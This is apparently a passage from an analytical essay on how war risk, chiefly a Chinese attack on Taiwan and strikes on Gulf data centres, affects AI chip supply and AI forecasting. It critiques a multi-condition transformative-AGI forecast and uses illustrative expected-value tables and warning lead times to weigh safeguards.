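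The next day, Amazon said it could not restart one site in the United Arab Emirates or several in Bahrain, where it lists three, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). It also could not recover data that customers had stored only at those sites. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the loss as permanent.

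Those customers could have avoided the loss by keeping a copy in another region. A week before the war, traders put the chance of an American strike by the end of February at 20%. If a customer thought a strike had a one-in-twenty chance of destroying their data, the risk of losing it was 1%. A copy was then worth making if it cost less than 1% of the data's value. Copies usually cost far less than that, so the customer didn't need a good forecast of war to decide.

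The buildings were harder to protect. The Emirates plan a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, and officials said that OpenAI would eventually take a fifth of it. By mid-September OpenAI had not signed a lease. The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Spreading data centres around the world protects their owners against a disaster in one place, but the Gulf sites added a risk of war.

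The war also threatened supplies that chipmakers need. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, a byproduct of natural gas processing that chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers. Qatar shipped no liquefied gas out of the Gulf until 10 May, so most of its helium presumably didn't get out either. Taiwan had also been buying a large share of its natural gas from Qatar. Yet Taiwan's exports through August were far above the previous year's, so any shortages did not halt its factories. Shortages may still have slowed production or raised prices, which the export figures might not show because they measure the value of goods rather than the number of chips made.

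Chipmakers evidently got through several months of disruption in the Gulf by drawing on stockpiles and other suppliers. That is little reassurance about a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off all imported materials at once. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its factories could run short of electricity even if no missiles hit them.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on derailment by war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the most explicit attempt to include such a war in an AI forecast. They estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

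| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes do not derail it | 90% |
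| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, mainly because of the first five conditions. If war could not derail AI, the product would rise only to 0.57%, and if none of the five kinds of derailment were possible, it would still be only 1.1%. A better forecast for Taiwan would therefore barely change the conclusion.

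The war estimate matters more to people who are optimistic about the technology. Someone who saw an 80% chance of the first five conditions all being met, and expected no other derailments, would get 56% after multiplying by the same 70% chance that war doesn't derail progress. But it would be a mistake to reuse the 70%, for a reason raised in the Effective Altruism Forum debate about the forecast.

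Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a war over Taiwan would make AI harder to build but not impossible. He thought the forecast should add up the things that slow AI down instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring every number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct answer, one half.

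Sanders replied that the 70% was the chance that no war would delay transformative AI beyond 2043, not the chance of avoiding war, and that he expected most wars not to cause such a delay. He and Allyn-Feuer thought that if transformative AI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would push it past 2043.

A war that delays AI reduces the chance of transformative AI by 2043 less if AI would otherwise arrive early. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a war in 2028 that would delay AI by three years. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive between 2029 and 2043, with every year equally likely, the delay would push a fifth of the possible arrivals past 2043, so the chance that war does not derail it is 94%. If it would otherwise arrive between 2039 and 2043, again with every year equally likely, the delay would push three-fifths of them past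 2043, and the chance falls to 82%. AI has progressed rapidly since 2023, which leaves more time to make up for a delay and makes it less likely that a war alone would push transformative AI past 2043.

Other critics thought the ten conditions were too closely related. Cheaper AI and greater chip production, for example, would probably happen together. If two events each have a 50% chance, both happen 25% of the time if they are unrelated, but up to 50% if they are linked. Several commenters called the forecast a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster makes almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

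Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for these links by making each estimate conditional on success at the earlier steps. Otherwise, their 46% for chip and power production would have been much lower. Multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, but it is hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, as the war estimate shows. One commenter pointed out that if chip production had grown massively, much of it would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and conceded that the war estimate might rely too much on where chips were being made in 2023.

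The same commenter noticed that the list included five events that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up, such as an international race. Adding three events of the second kind, each with a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, raised the answer from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% figures were guesses, but Sanders agreed that including such events was "very reasonable".

War itself could be one of those events, because governments at war might spend far more on AI. Another commenter guessed a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by about 2030. Nobody has much evidence for any such number, but leaving the possibility out of a forecast is the same as giving it a 0% chance.

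The forum post on Taiwan suggests a simpler approach, forecasting AI progress separately for a world with a war. Suppose a company is planning for an AI system that has a 60% chance of arriving within five years if there is no attack on Taiwan, and a 25% chance if there is one. The overall chance is 57% if the probability of an attack is 9.6%, and 52% if it is 22.6%. The company would learn more by refining either the 60% or the 25% estimate than by settling how likely an attack is.

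### When the disputed probability matters

Those two chances of an attack, 9.6% and 22.6%, come from compounding yearly risks of 2% and 5% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵ and 1 − 0.95⁵). The yearly risks are close to what two crowds' forecasts implied in November 2025, though the crowds were answering different questions. All the costs and losses below are illustrative.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion, lasts five years and would avert a $50 billion loss if China attacked. It pays for itself if the chance of an attack in that time is above 2/50, or 4%. Both estimates, 9.6% and 22.6%, are well above that, and the safeguard would avert an average loss of $4.8 billion at the lower one and $11.3 billion at the higher. People who disagree about which estimate is right should still agree to buy the safeguard, and they would waste money by researching the probability further.

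If the safeguard instead costs $2 billion every year, it pays for itself only if the risk is above 4% a year. Whether to buy it then depends on which estimate of the risk is right, because it loses about $1 billion a year at a risk of 2% and gains about $0.5 billion a year at 5%.

| Safeguard against a $50 billion loss | Pays if the risk is above | At 2% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion once, lasting five years | 4% over five years | Buy | Buy |
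| $2 billion every year | 4% a year | Don't buy | Buy |
| $15 billion once, lasting five years | 30% over five years | Don't buy | Don't buy |

A company that thinks both rates equally likely should use their average, 3.5%, and not buy the yearly safeguard. Knowing which rate was right would be worth up to $0.25 billion a year, because there is a 50% chance that the higher rate is right, in which case buying the safeguard would gain the company $0.5 billion a year. The company can't learn this just by waiting, since even five years without an attack would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

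The size of the loss is often more uncertain than the probability. If the first safeguard would avert only $20 billion, perhaps because a plant abroad makes older chips, it is worth its cost only if the probability is above 10%. The two estimates are then on opposite sides of the threshold again, though only just. A planner should therefore check how much of the loss a measure would prevent before spending much time on the odds of war.

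An AI company that loses its chip supply bears only part of the harm, and its competitors would be short of chips too. Even with an excellent forecast, it may therefore buy less protection than would be best for everyone.

### What can wait for a warning

Some safeguards must always be in place, but others can wait until an attack looks close. Cases since 1950 suggest how much notice to expect. The Washington Post published the American warning about Ukraine twelve weeks before the invasion. Charles Allen warned of an Iraqi operation eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Israel had less than ten hours' notice of the 1973 attack, and the United States had no useful warning of the seizure of Crimea. In April 2026 the United States began its blockade of Iran the day after announcing it. Forecasters are much worse at predicting when an attack will come than whether it will, so a plan that needs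 three months' notice will probably fail.

| Measure | Rough time needed | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy data and AI models to another region | Hours to days | Yes, but it is cheap enough to do now |
| Fly finished chips out of Taiwan | Days | Yes, if aircraft and buyers are ready |
| Move computing work to other data centres | Days to weeks | Only if they have spare capacity |
| Evacuate chip engineers | Weeks | Only with visas, housing and transport arranged |
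| Build up stocks of chips, materials and fuel | Months | No |
| Build packaging and chip plants | Years | No |

The times are rough estimates, but they differ so much that precision hardly matters. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. No warning in the record came even a third of that time before the invasion or blockade. Stocks were also low in 2021, when the typical American manufacturer had less than five days' supply of the chips it needed most.

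Amazon's experience in Bahrain is consistent with the table. Amazon had moved its operations off the site by early April, about a month after the first drones hit, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). It therefore had much less to lose there when Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the site.

Evacuating engineers is the hardest case. *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* asks how long it would take to get chip workers out and whether Taiwan could do it in time. People would also notice a mass departure, which could frighten everyone else on the island and might convince China that it had to act before the engineers left. A government that waited for a clear warning might then be afraid to use the plan.

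Waiting for a warning can still be better when a measure is expensive and quick. Suppose the risk of attack is 2% a year, and a measure that takes less than a week would avert a $50 billion loss. Suppose too that a warning comes in time for half of all attacks, and that one warning in four comes true, which is about what the best reading of Polymarket's prices achieved for events within a week. If the measure is always in place, it averts an average of $4.8 billion in losses over five years. If the planner takes it only after a warning, it averts $2.4 billion, but the chance of having to pay for it is only about one in five. Waiting is then better if the measure costs more than about $3 billion. Below that, taking it now is better, because too many attacks come without a timely warning.

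### Plans that change the risk

These calculations treat the chance of an attack as fixed, like the chance of an earthquake. But China and Iran can see where other countries build data centres and whom they refuse to sell chips to, and may respond.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped make the Gulf sites targets, first by treating investment in them as a test of loyalty and then by using them for its military. If so, companies increased their own risk by building there. But Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions to cause economic pain, as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes. It would have had the same reason to attack an expensive American data center even if the military had never used it.

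The main dispute about Taiwan in AI planning is over American export controls, which since October 2022 have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Some argue that the controls make an attack more likely, because if China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less if the factories are destroyed, and its rivals lose more. The controls also push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, which would make China less dependent on Taiwan in the long run.

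China would still lose a great deal by attacking Taiwan. According to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics & Peace, China lags in advanced chipmaking, and losing Taiwan's output could seriously undermine its ambitions. Even if China captured the factories intact, it would struggle to run them under sanctions and without many of their engineers. These losses would deter China less as its own chipmaking improved. The controls might therefore add little risk at first and more later, which makes four years without an attack weak evidence that they are safe.

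A race for AI could make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States would soon gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and that it needed Taiwan's factories to do so, they would have a reason to attack before it was too late, as Putin seems to have thought he had in 2022. But the American officials who judged an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely based this mainly on purges in the Chinese army and Taiwan's next election. This suggests that China's timing has so far depended more on those than on AI, though the officials may not know what Xi believes about AI.

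Some proposals try to lower the risk. *Global Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from Harvard's Ash Center, quotes a plan for "a targeted scorched-earth strategy", in which Taiwan and the United States would threaten to make the chip plants worthless to an invader. This threat could deter China only to the extent that China wants the plants, and China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. Carrying out the threat would also destroy the chip supply that AI developers want to protect. Threatening sanctions avoids that problem, but *Report evaluating Taiwan's tactics* argues that governments probably couldn't keep sanctions up, because they would hurt everyone involved.

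Building chip plants abroad could make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Pacific Forum warns that these plants could reduce Taiwan's strategic importance, and the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it needed the island less. But if China hopes to gain power over the rest of the world by controlling its chips, plants abroad make Taiwan less worth seizing. The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger, and so far the plants are too small and too far behind to have had much of either.

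A small rise in the risk of an attack could cancel the benefit to chip buyers of building plants abroad. Suppose an attack would cost the world's chip buyers $500 billion, and plants abroad would cut that to $400 billion. At a risk of 2% a year, the plants would lower the expected loss from $10 billion a year to $8 billion. If they also raised the risk to 2.5%, the expected loss would return to $10 billion. That rise is far too small for any forecaster to detect. Taiwan's people would be worse off after a much smaller rise, because a factory in Arizona would not reduce the number of them killed in a war.
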